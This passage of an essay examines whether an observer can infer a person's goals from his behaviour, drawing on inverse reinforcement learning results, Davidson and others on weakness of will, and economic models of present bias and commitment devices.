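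They prove a similar result about opposites. If $(p, R)$ fits the man, then so does $(-p, -R)$, and in a reasonable language the second is about as simple as the first. In the desk example, reversing both signs in "wants to write, plans badly" gives rewards of −1 for writing and 0 for browsing, and −1 for saying "write" and 0 for saying "browse". Adding 1 to each changes no preference and gives the rewards of the man who wants to browse and reports falsely. So for every description on which he wants to write, there is another, about as simple, on which he wants to browse.

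Explanations of nearly equal complexity can still differ greatly in probability, however. On the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves the probability, so an explanation ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less likely. But the two minus signs don't give a believer in Occam's razor grounds to choose, because which explanation needs them depends on the language. One engineer may describe a machine as minimising a cost and another may describe the same machine as maximising a reward, and someone still has to specify which number represents what the machine wants.

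The paper's boldest claim is that the sensible decomposition is *more* complicated than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture. Without it, they have shown only that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, and the sensible pair may be too. They offer three arguments for the conjecture.

One argument is that a sensible account has to contain a lot of detail about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account must include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that any such account depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle called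 the Allais paradox. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring goals from behaviour.

These arguments are weak because they mostly show that the sensible pair is complicated, not that it is more complicated than the policy. A human policy is also enormously complicated. If the brain forms wants and then plans imperfectly to satisfy them, the shortest program for $\pi$ might have one part for the wants and another for the planning. The degenerate pairs all contain $\pi$, so they would then be slightly longer than the sensible pair they were built from. The argument from past failure is also doubtful, because physicists haven't finished finding the laws of nature either, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics.

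A defender of the conjecture can reply that physicists are trying to predict events. For a person, that means learning his policy, and simplicity may well be enough for that. Further dividing the policy into goals and mistakes changes no prediction. A sensible pair of goals and mistakes has to produce both the policy and a record of how badly the man errs in each situation. The pair can be as short as the policy only if there is a simple way to derive that record from the policy, and nobody has found one. This argument makes the conjecture plausible but falls well short of proving it.

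*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) also challenges the conjecture, by denying that human values are irreducibly complex. People value many things as means to other things, so someone who knows a few of a person's values can infer more of them. If so, the reward function may be shorter than it looks. But these inferences assume that the person's values are instrumentally rational, and the observer was trying to avoid assumptions of that kind. They also do little to simplify the planner, which has to contain all the detail about the person's mistakes.

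Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. If the observer counts running time as well as length, the greedy pair looks slow because its planner has to call $\pi$ once for every available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a version that calls it only once, and the indifferent pair is not slow anyway. She could instead require the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated. That excludes all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

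### Would it help to read the code?

So far the observer has known only the man's policy. Anyone who accepts the algorithm claim will say she lacks the relevant evidence, because his goals may depend on how he arrives at his actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann have an example that seems to support this. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one pair of cards in his hand would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She decides to call, which ends the hand. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Suppose we can read her program. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half, so she seems to want the money. In the other, it estimates her chance of winning from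 Bob's manner and calls if the chance is below one half, so she seems to want Bob to win.

This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. If we rename "chance that Alice wins" to "chance that Bob wins" in the second version, Alice now calls when she thinks Bob will probably lose, and she called this time because she thought his confidence was a bluff. The rest of the program and its output are the same, but she wants the money again.

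Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that it would not, unless one also had a function that took in a snapshot of the model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong deals with the problem by distinguishing three levels of knowledge about an agent.

- Black-box knowledge is knowledge of the agent's policy.
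- White-box knowledge adds the internal steps, without any indication of what they are for. It is like reading a program after someone has replaced all the names with random strings.
- Structured white-box knowledge adds the labels, so that one part of the program is "beliefs", another is "preferences" and another is "action selector".

We cannot deduce any level from the one before it. Many programs produce the same behaviour, but simplicity is quite a good guide to which one is running. Armstrong thinks simplicity fails at the next step, from the bare program to the labelled one. Someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without otherwise changing the program's diagram. They could also shrink those two parts to wires and call the rest "action selector", which gives the indifferent pair again, or expand "preferences" to cover nearly everything, which gives the greedy pair.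 These last two labellings are simpler than a sensible one because they don't require specifying where one part ends and another begins.

One reply is that good programs are divided into parts for a reason. When two hockey teams change ends after the first period, an observer who has described each team's aim separately from its skills only has to change which net each team is shooting at. An observer whose description mixes aims and skills together would have to rewrite all of it. This is decent evidence that goals are a useful part of a description. But the division that makes a program shortest need not be the one that separates what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes.

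A more radical objection is that preferences may be no part of the code at all. Suppose that the brain has parameters $a$, $b$, $c$ and so on, and that

$$\text{preferences} = f(a, b, c, \ldots)$$

where only onlookers ever compute $f$. Then a search through the code for the part labelled "preferences" would fail, even though statements about the man's preferences might be perfectly useful. Armstrong agreed that preferences are an interpretation, as in his definition of wanting. It doesn't follow that one $f$ is as good as another, any more than the average height of a crowd is a matter of taste because nobody in the crowd has computed it.

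Armstrong's own remedy is to add requirements for what counts as a belief or a preference. For example, we expect preferences to change much more slowly than beliefs when new information comes in, so the observer can no longer swap the two labels freely. For Alice, we could require that beliefs roughly track the facts. If the mystery variable is usually high in the hands she goes on to win, "chance that Alice wins" is the better name for it. These requirements are still assumptions that can't be found in any code, but hardly anyone who uses the words "belief" and "preference" would reject them.

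The desk case remains harder than the poker case. The observer might look inside the man's brain and find a state that ranks writing above browsing, helps him plan his week and loses to habit every evening. A critic will call this state a goal, and a reductionist can follow Arpaly and call it a belief. They agree about every internal step and every action. To decide between them, we would have to agree on how much of his behavior a state must control before it counts as something he wants.

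### Assuming particular biases

People do infer each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. An earlier project had shown what an algorithm can do with some of these assumptions built in.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people walking around a small grid of streets in search of lunch. Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop. Alice's route would make no sense if she always did what she preferred, because another branch of the donut shop is slightly closer to where she starts.

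Their algorithm allows for agents who have false beliefs, and for agents who give extra weight to rewards that are close at hand. The second kind may be naive, failing to foresee that they will be tempted, or sophisticated, knowing it in advance. The algorithm starts with a range of possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, strength of bias and amount of random error. It computes how likely each agent would be to take the observed route, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

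$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a complete description of an agent. From Alice's route, the algorithm infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe to the donut shop, since she headed for the cafe, but not strongly enough to walk past the donuts.

In one example, an agent eats at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. An algorithm without the bias infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as noise. The algorithm with the bias gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, because the agent took the long way round on that trip. Evans and his colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them also inferred a preference for the cafe.

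That last number is weaker support than it seems, because the reported interval of 7 points either way includes an even split. (If each person gave one yes-or-no answer, 7 points is about one standard error, and a 95 per cent interval would be nearer 14.) The other experiments are more convincing. After learning that the walker knew the area and seeing earlier trips on which the walker had gone to the cafe, 120 people gave their highest ratings to the explanations in terms of giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Without that background, people more often suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer shop or liked the other one better, and the algorithm ranked those explanations higher too.

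A critic can infer a preference that most of an agent's choices go against, and can use it to predict which route the agent will take on a new map. An observer who already knew the agent's whole policy wouldn't need the inferred preference to make that prediction, but real observers see only a few of the agent's lunch choices and have to guess the rest.

The result depends heavily on which agents Evans and colleagues left out. Their range of agents excludes all three degenerate pairs before any observations are made. Every agent in it pursues its utilities, with more or less error and a bias of a known form, so none acts to get as little utility as possible, and none ignores its utilities and follows a fixed script. Nor can any agent have the goal of doing whatever it does, because utilities attach to restaurants.

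The algorithm is also built on a less obvious assumption, that the extra weight on nearby rewards is a defect in planning and the agent's preferences are the utilities that remain when the weight is removed. A reductionist could describe the same agent as someone who wants donuts very much when they are close. This would move the weight from the planner to the reward function without changing the mathematics. Evans and colleagues support their choice by showing that ordinary people interpret the walkers similarly, and they name finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work. Their comparison is a good test of whether an algorithm interprets people as people do, but it can't show that those interpretations are right.

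### Later results

More recently, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, asked how much an observer can learn if she knows exactly which bias a person has. They study agents with a bias towards the present, and use a gym membership as an example. A resolute agent buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent buys it, intending to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it never buys the membership.

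The observer can't recover the reward function even if she knows which of these types she is watching, how strong the bias is and how much random error there is, and has unlimited data from one environment. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any environment where every episode ends, each reward function has a counterpart that produces exactly the same biased behaviour but a different best policy for an agent without the bias. This is a problem for critics because by the man's real goal they usually mean what he would do if he weren't biased. However, the proof covers only behaviour in one environment, and critics can also use other evidence.

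Several environments can be much more informative than one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews how economists and computer scientists have tried to identify preferences from behaviour. Neither group can do so without restrictions, but one result it covers is that an observer can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two environments that work in sufficiently different ways. This result assumes that the agent has no bias towards the present and that the observer already knows how it plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions for identifying a goal from behavioural experiments alone. The agent must be an optimal maximiser that generalises perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must see everything and be able to design those environments.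 No one arguing about akrasia can assume that the agent is an optimal maximiser.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume that people learn, rather than that they have a fixed bias. They consider someone who chooses badly at first, perhaps because he doesn't yet know which films he likes, but whose average regret shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then find out what is best for him by predicting, at each step, a reward of 1 for whatever he did last time in that situation and 0 for everything else.

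This is the greedy pair's reward function, $R_\pi$, applied to his latest choice. It does no harm here, because the assumption about learning guarantees that his actions will come to match what he wants, but it identifies only his best option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover how much he values each option if the observer may assume only that his regret shrinks. She can recover this, given a fixed scale, if she instead assumes that he chooses with a known amount of random error and that his estimates of the rewards become accurate over time.

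Both assumptions suit a man who is discovering his taste in films but not, if the critic is right about him, the man at the desk. If he wants to write and has browsed every evening for ten years, his average regret is not shrinking. An observer who assumes that it is shrinking must conclude that he wants to browse.

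## Davidson's man who gets up to brush his teeth

The man who watches videos and the walker who stops for donuts both give in to something pleasant, as do most of the weak-willed people in philosophy books. Donald Davidson thought that such examples had confused philosophers about what weakness of will is. His paper "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), gives an example in which a weak-willed man forgoes the pleasant option.

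A man has just settled into bed after a hard day when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and at his age they decay slowly, so missing one night won't matter much. Getting up would spoil his calm and might make him sleep badly. All things considered, he judges it better to stay in bed. But his feeling that he ought to brush his teeth is too strong, and he wearily gets up and brushes them.

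Davidson found that the usual accounts of weakness of will mixed two ideas. One is that desire can lead people to act against what they judge best. The other is that this desire is always selfish or animal and always defeats duty. He wanted to explain the first and drop the second. Someone who cares only about his own pleasure can also act against his judgement, by taking a small pleasure now that he knows will deprive him of a larger one later. Davidson wrote that he knew of no clear case of a philosopher who had seen weakness of will as a problem about action rather than morality. John Stuart Mill came close when he observed that people often choose the nearer of two bodily pleasures while knowing that it is worth less, but his example was people who ruin their health by sensual indulgence.

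The case also makes some familiar explanations harder to use. A man who says "I want to write" may only be saying what others approve of, but few people approve of going to bed with dirty teeth, so this man's judgement can hardly be lip service. Socrates blamed errors of measurement that make near pleasures look large. Here the warm bed is near and any benefit to the teeth is years away, yet the man gets up. The algorithm that Evans and colleagues built, which explains lapses by the extra weight people give to nearby rewards, would also expect him to stay where he is. (The nagging feeling is near too, though, and he may get up partly to be rid of it.)

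### Three principles that seem to clash

Davidson thought that each of the following was self-evident, at least in some wording.

- **From judging to wanting:** if someone judges that one action would be better than another, he wants to do it more.
- **From wanting to acting:** if he wants to do one action more than another, and believes he is free to do either, then he will do the one he wants more if he intentionally does either of them.
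- **Akrasia:** people sometimes intentionally do one thing while judging that, all things considered, something else they could do would be better.

Let $s$ be staying in bed and $b$ be brushing. The man judges $s$ better than $b$, so he wants to do $s$ more. He believes he is free to do either. So if he intentionally does either, he will stay in bed:

$$s \succ_{\text{judged}} b \;\Rightarrow\; s \succ_{\text{wanted}} b \;\Rightarrow\; \text{he does } s$$

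But he intentionally does $b$. Anyone who accepts the first two principles therefore seems forced to deny that his case is possible.

Davidson doubted the easiest solution, which is that people often don't want to do what they think they should. He agreed that we talk this way, but he thought that when we do, we restrict "wanting" to what attracts us selfishly, or use "ought" for what other people expect of us. We are also drawn to the opposite view, that a sincere belief about what is best must show somehow in a person's inclinations. He warned that the puzzle will return if any word can replace "wants" in both principles. The philosopher E. J. Lemmon had written that akrasia plainly exists, so anyone who finds it a problem has already made a mistake. Davidson replied that a person can know he has made a mistake without knowing what it is.

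### Where the reasons point and what he concludes

Davidson's own solution begins with a difficulty about reasons in general. Thomas Aquinas had described a weak-willed man with two arguments available to him. He can reason that fornication is unlawful and this is fornication, so he should refrain. He can also reason that pleasure is to be pursued and this is pleasant, so he should go ahead. If both arguments are valid and all their premises are acceptable, he is committed to a contradiction. But so is a strong-willed person who can save a life only by lying. Since people often have reasons on both sides, Davidson concluded that the arguments must have a different form.

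He compared them to weather forecasts. A falling barometer makes rain almost certain, let us say, and a red sky at night makes it almost certain that there will be no rain. If we see both, we shouldn't conclude that it will almost certainly rain and almost certainly won't. What we know is how each piece of evidence bears on rain. Davidson treated reasons for action in the same way and wrote pf, for *prima facie*, for the relation between a comparison and the considerations that support it. The man in bed accepts all of these:

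$$\mathrm{pf}(b \succ s,\ \text{brushing protects his teeth})$$

$$\mathrm{pf}(s \succ b,\ \text{staying put protects his calm and his sleep})$$

$$\mathrm{pf}(s \succ b,\ e)$$

Here $e$ is everything he knows, believes or values that seems relevant. The last line is his judgement that staying in bed is better, all things considered. Like the other two, it is only a judgement about which option certain considerations favour, so none of the three contradicts the unconditional judgement $b \succ s$, that brushing is simply better.

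Davidson held that only unconditional judgements lead directly to intentional action. On his account, the man judges that everything he knows favours staying in bed, but he concludes that brushing is better, wants to brush more, and brushes. All three principles can be true because the two about judging and wanting apply to the unconditional judgement, while akrasia is a conflict with the all-things-considered one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Hercule Poirot, who may think that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it.

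According to Davidson, the man is still irrational because he violates the principle of continence, which requires people to do whatever they judge best on the basis of all the relevant reasons available. It resembles the rule in science that one should believe the hypothesis the total evidence supports. The man has a reason to brush, since it protects his teeth, but he has no reason to act on it over the better ones. He brushes anyway because that reason causes him to, and the reason that moves a person most strongly need not be the one he thinks best.

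Many philosophers think that this solution leaves out the hardest cases. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. A friend points out that his reasons for abstaining seem stronger, and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. The man who gets up to brush his teeth could say the same of what he is doing. Nothing suggests that Sam has stopped short of a conclusion as Poirot did, yet Davidson has to say that he has.

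Bayne (2003), in *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will*, adds that an akratic person may make no second comparison. Someone who thinks it better to feed a hungry stranger than his dog might feed the dog because of its kindly face, without judging that feeding the dog is better. This seems true to life. Bayne also objects that reasons such as the dog's loyalty could not be among a person's reasons for feeding the stranger. This is less convincing, because Davidson's $e$ includes the considerations on both sides, and the person can take the dog's loyalty into account and find that it is outweighed.

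### Which principle each side needs

If Davidson is right, his example supports critics of reductionism much less than they might hope. The man wants to brush his teeth more than he wants to stay in bed, and he acts on the stronger want. His action conflicts with his judgment about what he has most reason to do, but a reductionist about goals can accept that people make such judgments.

A reductionist must keep the principle that links wanting to acting, because it lets him infer from a free and intentional action that the agent did not want any available alternative more. He can give up the principle that links judging to wanting without losing anything, and say that the man judged it better to stay in bed but never wanted to stay there more than he wanted to brush his teeth.

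For the same reason, a critic gains little by rejecting the link between judging and wanting. That would allow for an agent who fails to do what he thinks best, but not one who fails to pursue what he most wants. To allow for the second, the critic has to reject the link between wanting and acting, and say that the man's main goal that night was to stay in bed but he freely got up anyway.

This sounds odd when put so baldly, and critics usually soften it by distinguishing two senses of wanting. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that how strongly a want moves someone may not match how highly he values its object. The man's want to brush his teeth moved him most, even though he ranked staying in bed higher. A critic who calls what the man ranks highest his goal therefore denies that the top-ranked goal always produces the action.

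Whether the reductionist's principle is informative depends on how he finds out what people want. If "he wanted it more" just means "he did it", the principle can't fail, and the man's goal is the goal of the greedy pair, to do whatever he does. If the reductionist infers wants from earlier choices, he can be wrong. Suppose the man reaches the bathroom and finds the water turned off. Judging by years of brushing every night, a reductionist should expect him to be annoyed and to look for a bottle of water. A critic who believed the man's remark that he would be better off in bed should expect him to be relieved. If the man goes happily back to bed, the reductionist can say that he wanted to quiet his conscience and that the dry tap did this for him. That account is reasonable, but the reductionist gave it only afterwards, while the critic used the man's remark to predict what he did.

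### Hare's command and Watson's question

R. M. Hare held that a sincere "I ought" is a command to oneself, so he would deny that this case could occur as described. He argued that such judgements function to guide conduct, and that they can do so only if they entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?" That answer has to be a command, such as "let me stay in bed", rather than a description, such as "brushing prevents decay".

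Hare called it a tautology that people carry out the commands they accept for themselves whenever they can. On his view, if the man could have stayed in bed but got up, this entails that he did not sincerely judge that he ought to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hare sometimes used weaker words than "entail", but that his conclusion requires entailment.

Hare argued that unless moral judgements were commands, there would be no puzzle about moral weakness. Davidson objected that Hare had confused the content of a judgement with the act of making it. The puzzle requires only the principle that anyone who makes such a judgement wants to act on it, whatever the judgement means. Somebody could hold that "better" just means "more pleasant" and still think that everyone wants whatever they believe to be more pleasant.

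Hare usually explained apparent weakness of will by saying that the agent is repeating other people's standards or, like Medea in her fury, is unable to resist. Neither explanation fits a tired man who has decided that his teeth can wait. Hare's best reply would probably be that the man really thought he ought to brush, as his feeling suggests, and thought of staying in bed only as more comfortable. But the man had already considered both his teeth and his comfort when he concluded that it was better to stay in bed. If the only reason to say he concluded otherwise is that he got up, then "he did what he judged best" means only that he got up.

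Gary Watson accepted that people knowingly act against their better judgement, but doubted that weak-willed people can resist their desires any more than compelled people can. Davidson's man illustrates this doubt, because a feeling that was "too strong" for him sounds like one he couldn't resist.

A natural but incomplete answer to Watson is to look at the rest of the man's policy. If he would have stayed in bed had the bathroom been at the far end of a freezing house, the feeling was not irresistible, whereas a compulsive hand-washer might make the walk anyway. A reductionist can use this test as easily as a critic can, since it concerns only what the man would do. The answer is incomplete because the cold gives the man a new reason to stay in bed, and he might have been able to resist the feeling with that reason but not without it.

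Watson also argued that anyone who chooses not to carry out a judgement must have changed it. Wall (2009), in *Akrasia and self-control*, replies that this assumes a "principle of closure of evaluation", which can fail. On a natural reading, the principle is that someone who judges an option best also judges best whatever it requires. Staying in bed requires the man to ignore his conscience. He may have judged it best to stay without asking whether resisting his conscience was worth the effort, so he can stop resisting and get up while still judging it best to stay in bed. This answers this argument of Watson's, but it leaves open whether the man could have kept resisting.

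Another proposal separates weakness of will from compulsion by why the person acts on a desire. People usually try to satisfy a desire, but Watson had noticed in 1975 that a compulsive person acts merely to get rid of one. If the man would have been just as glad to take a tablet that removed the desire, his brushing looks more like the hand-washer's. August Gorman (2023), in *What is the difference between weakness of will and compulsion*, considers drawing the line by whether the agent in some way identifies with the motive, an idea often connected with Harry Frankfurt's theory of desires about desires. This avoids asking what the man was able to do, but it is awkward for a critic, because the more completely he says that the man's real self wanted to stay in bed, the less the brushing looks like something the man did.

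### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton argued in a 1999 essay that ordinary people use "weakness of will" to mean a failure to stick to one's plans, and that philosophers had been studying the wrong thing. The relevant plans are resolutions, intentions a person forms to hold out against inclinations he expects to feel later. Suppose a person resolves on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday, because he expects to feel lazy. If he then feels lazy and drops the plan, he is weak. If he drops it because he breaks his leg on Tuesday morning, he isn't weak, because it was reasonable to revise his intention.

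Davidson's man is akratic but not weak-willed in Holton's sense, since he had made no resolution. If he had resolved at dinner to ignore his conscience and get some sleep, but then got up anyway, he might have been both. The Monday runner could be weak-willed without being akratic if by Tuesday he has persuaded himself that running is overrated, since not running would then agree with his current judgement.

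Ordinary people probably don't mean this by "weakness of will". Joshua May and Holton later tested the question experimentally in *What in the world is weakness of will?* and concluded that neither Holton's earlier account nor Mele's was quite right. People seem to apply the phrase loosely, based on several factors.

A reductionist can accept most of Holton's account. On Monday the runner's algorithm forms an intention, which affects what he does for a while, and on Tuesday the algorithm discards it. He doesn't need to have, at any moment, a goal that he is failing to pursue. But the reductionist can't tell from the algorithm whether discarding the intention was unreasonable. Holton says that there is no purely descriptive test for weakness, because whoever calls the runner weak must judge whether he should have kept his resolution. In one of Holton's examples, a man foolishly resolves to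 go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If he gives up after a day, he shows some sense rather than weakness. So a reductionist can describe every step of the runner's lapse but needs a standard from outside the algorithm to call it a lapse, as we would expect on the interpretation view.

Holton's account, however, still leaves the reductionist with the harder problem. Alison McIntyre points out that some people break a resolution while still believing that keeping it would be best. She thinks they are usually more rational than those who talk themselves out of the belief, since they at least stay clear about their reasons. They are also akratic in Davidson's sense, so the reductionist still has to settle whether their belief is a goal.

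### Giving the goals to parts of the man

If one person seems to have conflicting goals, perhaps each goal belongs to a different part of him. Davidson was wary of this idea in 1970. He objected to an old picture in which reason and passion fight and the stronger wins, because it leaves nobody to weigh the considerations or take the blame. He preferred a rival picture in which a third figure, the Will, decides the contest. But he noticed that this brings back the original puzzle, because we must then ask how the Will can judge one course better and choose the other.

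Davidson later came to think that some division of the mind was needed. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (2004, first published in 1982), he calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason", meaning that only a mostly rational creature can be irrational. This makes irrationality hard to explain, because a theorist who finds too good a reason for what the man did has made him rational after all, and one who finds no pattern in his thoughts can no longer say what he believes or wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, Davidson suggested that akrasia makes most sense when distinct sub-systems of the mind operate to some degree autonomously.

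Dividing the mind helps explain akrasia, which seems to need a mental cause that is not a reason for its effect. Such causes are common between two people. A neighbour's wish to practise the violin may cause a man to get out of bed, but it isn't his reason for getting up. If a mind has partly separate parts, a state in one may affect another in a similar way.

Kaj Sotala gives a more detailed account in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, where he models the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no simple chain of command. A planning subagent looks for the best course of action. Others, which he calls protectors, a term taken from a form of therapy, develop after bad experiences and can override the planning subagent to prevent a repetition. In his example, Eric learned as a child that it was unsafe to refuse anybody anything, and the resulting protector makes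 him agree to too much as an adult. He then develops a second protector that keeps him away from people who might ask for things, and a third that makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for refusing. His planning subagent may see that this is a poor way to live, but it can't overrule the protectors.

Sotala connects this to a model of the basal ganglia, which help select actions. Brain systems send signals for or against an action, which he calls bids. A strong bid causes its rivals to be inhibited until one action is dominant. Long practice and stress both favour habit over deliberation. Tooth-brushing is a well-practised habit, and Davidson's man has had a hard day. Perhaps a system that works out the consequences bids for staying in bed, while a habit, or a protector that formed when his parents scolded him, bids for getting up and wins. Sotala concludes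 that akrasia is disagreement among subagents. When people "know" that a change would be good but don't make it, some of their subsystems are convinced and others are not, so "the system's overall judgment" is to carry on as before.

A reductionist can reply that each part simply does what it does. The habit responds to a cue, as Alexander's robot responds to blue. The planning subagent succeeds in sending its bid even if the bid loses. No part has a goal that its own behaviour fails to express, so the critics' view is false of the parts, and the reductionist holds that a person is nothing more than those parts.

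This reply is right about the habit but doesn't examine the planning subagent closely enough. To call the subagent's signal a bid *for staying in bed*, we have to say what would happen if the signal won, or what the calculation behind it was about. If a toothache would have changed the result of that calculation, the signal depends on what would be good for the man, and it passes the kind of test for a goal that Alexander's robot fails. A critic can then say that something in the man aimed at his staying in bed, and that his action failed to express that aim. The reductionist will answer that this goal belonged to the subagent and not to the man.

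There is disagreement about which part of the man, if any, is the agent. If he is the planning subagent, another system moved his legs, and he is like the ashamed module that watches the robot's laser fire. That is closer to compulsion than to akrasia. If he is the whole system, the winning bid is his own, and Sotala's phrase "overall judgment" suggests that he judged it better to get up. This reading has the same problem as Hare's view, because it discards the judgement that made the case puzzling. The phrase is also misleading, because the bid won a contest between signals, and no part of the system need have compared the two options and concluded that getting up was better. Akrasia requires one agent who both makes the judgement and performs the action, so an account that assigns these to different parts has to explain how they belong to one agent.

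Subagents also make it very easy to explain an action after the event, because a theorist can always posit another protector. Sotala's account is less open to this problem where it has implications for other occasions. In the therapy he describes, a protector relaxes when the person revisits the memory behind it and finds that the danger has passed. Suppose the man remembers the scolding, sees that nobody will scold him now, and from then on sometimes stays in bed without having brushed. That would be some evidence for a protector and against a settled preference for clean teeth. The evidence would be stronger if he still brushed as carefully as ever on nights when he wasn't tired.

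There may be no sharp answer to which part of the man is the agent, but some answers are better than others. If one system makes his dental appointments, gets him to work and composes most of what he says, there is good reason to count its goals as his, even if a habit overrides it at eleven at night. There would be almost no reason to count the goals of a system that only ever produced the remark "I'd be better off in bed".

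## A procrastinator who foresees his own failure

When someone only says he has a goal, it is hard to tell whether he has it. It is better evidence if he pays to stop himself from acting against it, as some people do. The man with the videos might buy software at noon that blocks video sites until midnight. Such software is a commitment device, an arrangement by which an agent restricts or penalises his own later choices. If he wanted only what he regularly chooses, it is hard to see why he would spend money on one.

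Economists explain such purchases by present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards. *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) credits Robert Strotz with the first analysis of self-control problems, in 1956. The psychiatrist George Ainslie developed the idea in psychology, and David Laibson gave economists the simple version that many now use.

### Six tomorrow or ten the day after

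Suppose the man halves the value of any delayed reward, however long the delay. On Tuesday evening he can watch videos, which will be worth 6 to him immediately, or write, which will be worth 10 to him on Wednesday, when he has a draft.

| When he considers it | Videos on Tuesday | A draft on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 5 |
| Tuesday evening | 6 | 5 |

On Monday the procrastinator prefers writing to watching videos. On Tuesday evening he watches the videos because their reward is now immediate, even though they are no better than before.

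Ordinary impatience would not produce this switch. If he took a fifth off the value of a reward for each day of waiting, the videos would be worth 4.8 on Monday and the draft 6.4. On Tuesday they would be worth 6 and 8, and he would still write. The usual formula combines both kinds of discounting:

$$U_0 = u_0 + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta^t u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is what he enjoys at time $t$, $\delta$ is ordinary impatience, and $\beta$ is the weight he gives to everything that isn't immediate. In the example, $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$. Ainslie's own curve is a hyperbola, which falls steeply over short delays and then flattens, and it produces the same kind of switch.

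If the man foresees on Monday that he will watch videos on Tuesday instead of writing, he expects an outcome he now values at 3. Blocking the videos would get him an outcome he now values at 5, so he would pay up to 2 on Monday for software that does this. If he doesn't foresee it, he expects to write anyway and would pay nothing.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe people who know they are biased but underestimate how much. This can leave them worse off than if they had not foreseen the bias at all. Suppose the man arranges to pay a fine if he watches videos on Tuesday. To deter him, the fine has to be more than 1, since watching is worth 6 and writing 5. But if he thinks he will give delayed rewards a weight of 0.55, he expects writing to be worth 5.5, and a fine of 0.75 looks sufficient. On Tuesday, watching is still worth 5.25 after the fine and writing is worth only 5, so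 he watches and pays.

Accurate foresight can do harm too. In *Commitment*, Collins imagines someone who can see a passable film today, worth 6, a good one next week, worth 10, or a great one in two weeks, worth 16. He halves the value of any delayed reward, so today the films are worth 6, 5 and 8 to him, and he would like to wait for the great one. But next week the good film will be worth 10 and the great one only 8. He knows that he would then choose the good film, so his real choice is between 6 today and 5 next week, and he sees the passable film. Someone without this self-knowledge would wait a week and then see the good one. He could avoid the problem by buying a ticket for the great film today, provided he couldn't return or resell it, and it would be worth paying up to 2 extra for such a ticket.

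### Choosing a snack twice

To find out whether people switch in this way, Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person said which snack they would want in a week. The healthy ones were apples and bananas, and the others were chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. A week later the researchers came back, said they had no record of the earlier choices, and let everyone choose again.

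Ninety-nine people had asked for fruit. About 70 of them took something else when the time came, whereas only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Misjudged hunger can't fully explain this. People did misjudge how hungry they would be, since those who made the advance choice late in the afternoon asked for less fruit than those who had just eaten lunch. But some people made both choices just after lunch, so they could predict their later appetite from their current one. Of this group, 74 per cent asked for fruit, and 62 per cent of those then changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

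They also show how present bias could account for the result. Suppose fruit is worth 25 immediately and 200 later, through better health, while chocolate is worth 100 immediately and 100 later. If delayed rewards are halved, chocolate is worth more at the moment of eating, by 150 to 125. A week in advance, all the rewards are delayed, so all are halved, and fruit is worth more, by 112.5 to 100.

However, people can change their choices without having any bias. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, examine experiments in which people choose once in advance and again after they have learned more. Imagine an office worker who slightly prefers chocolate on seven days out of ten, by 1 unit, but feels queasy on the other three, when fruit is better by 5. She doesn't know in advance which sort of day it will be. On average fruit is better for her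 by

$$0.3 \times 5 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.8$$

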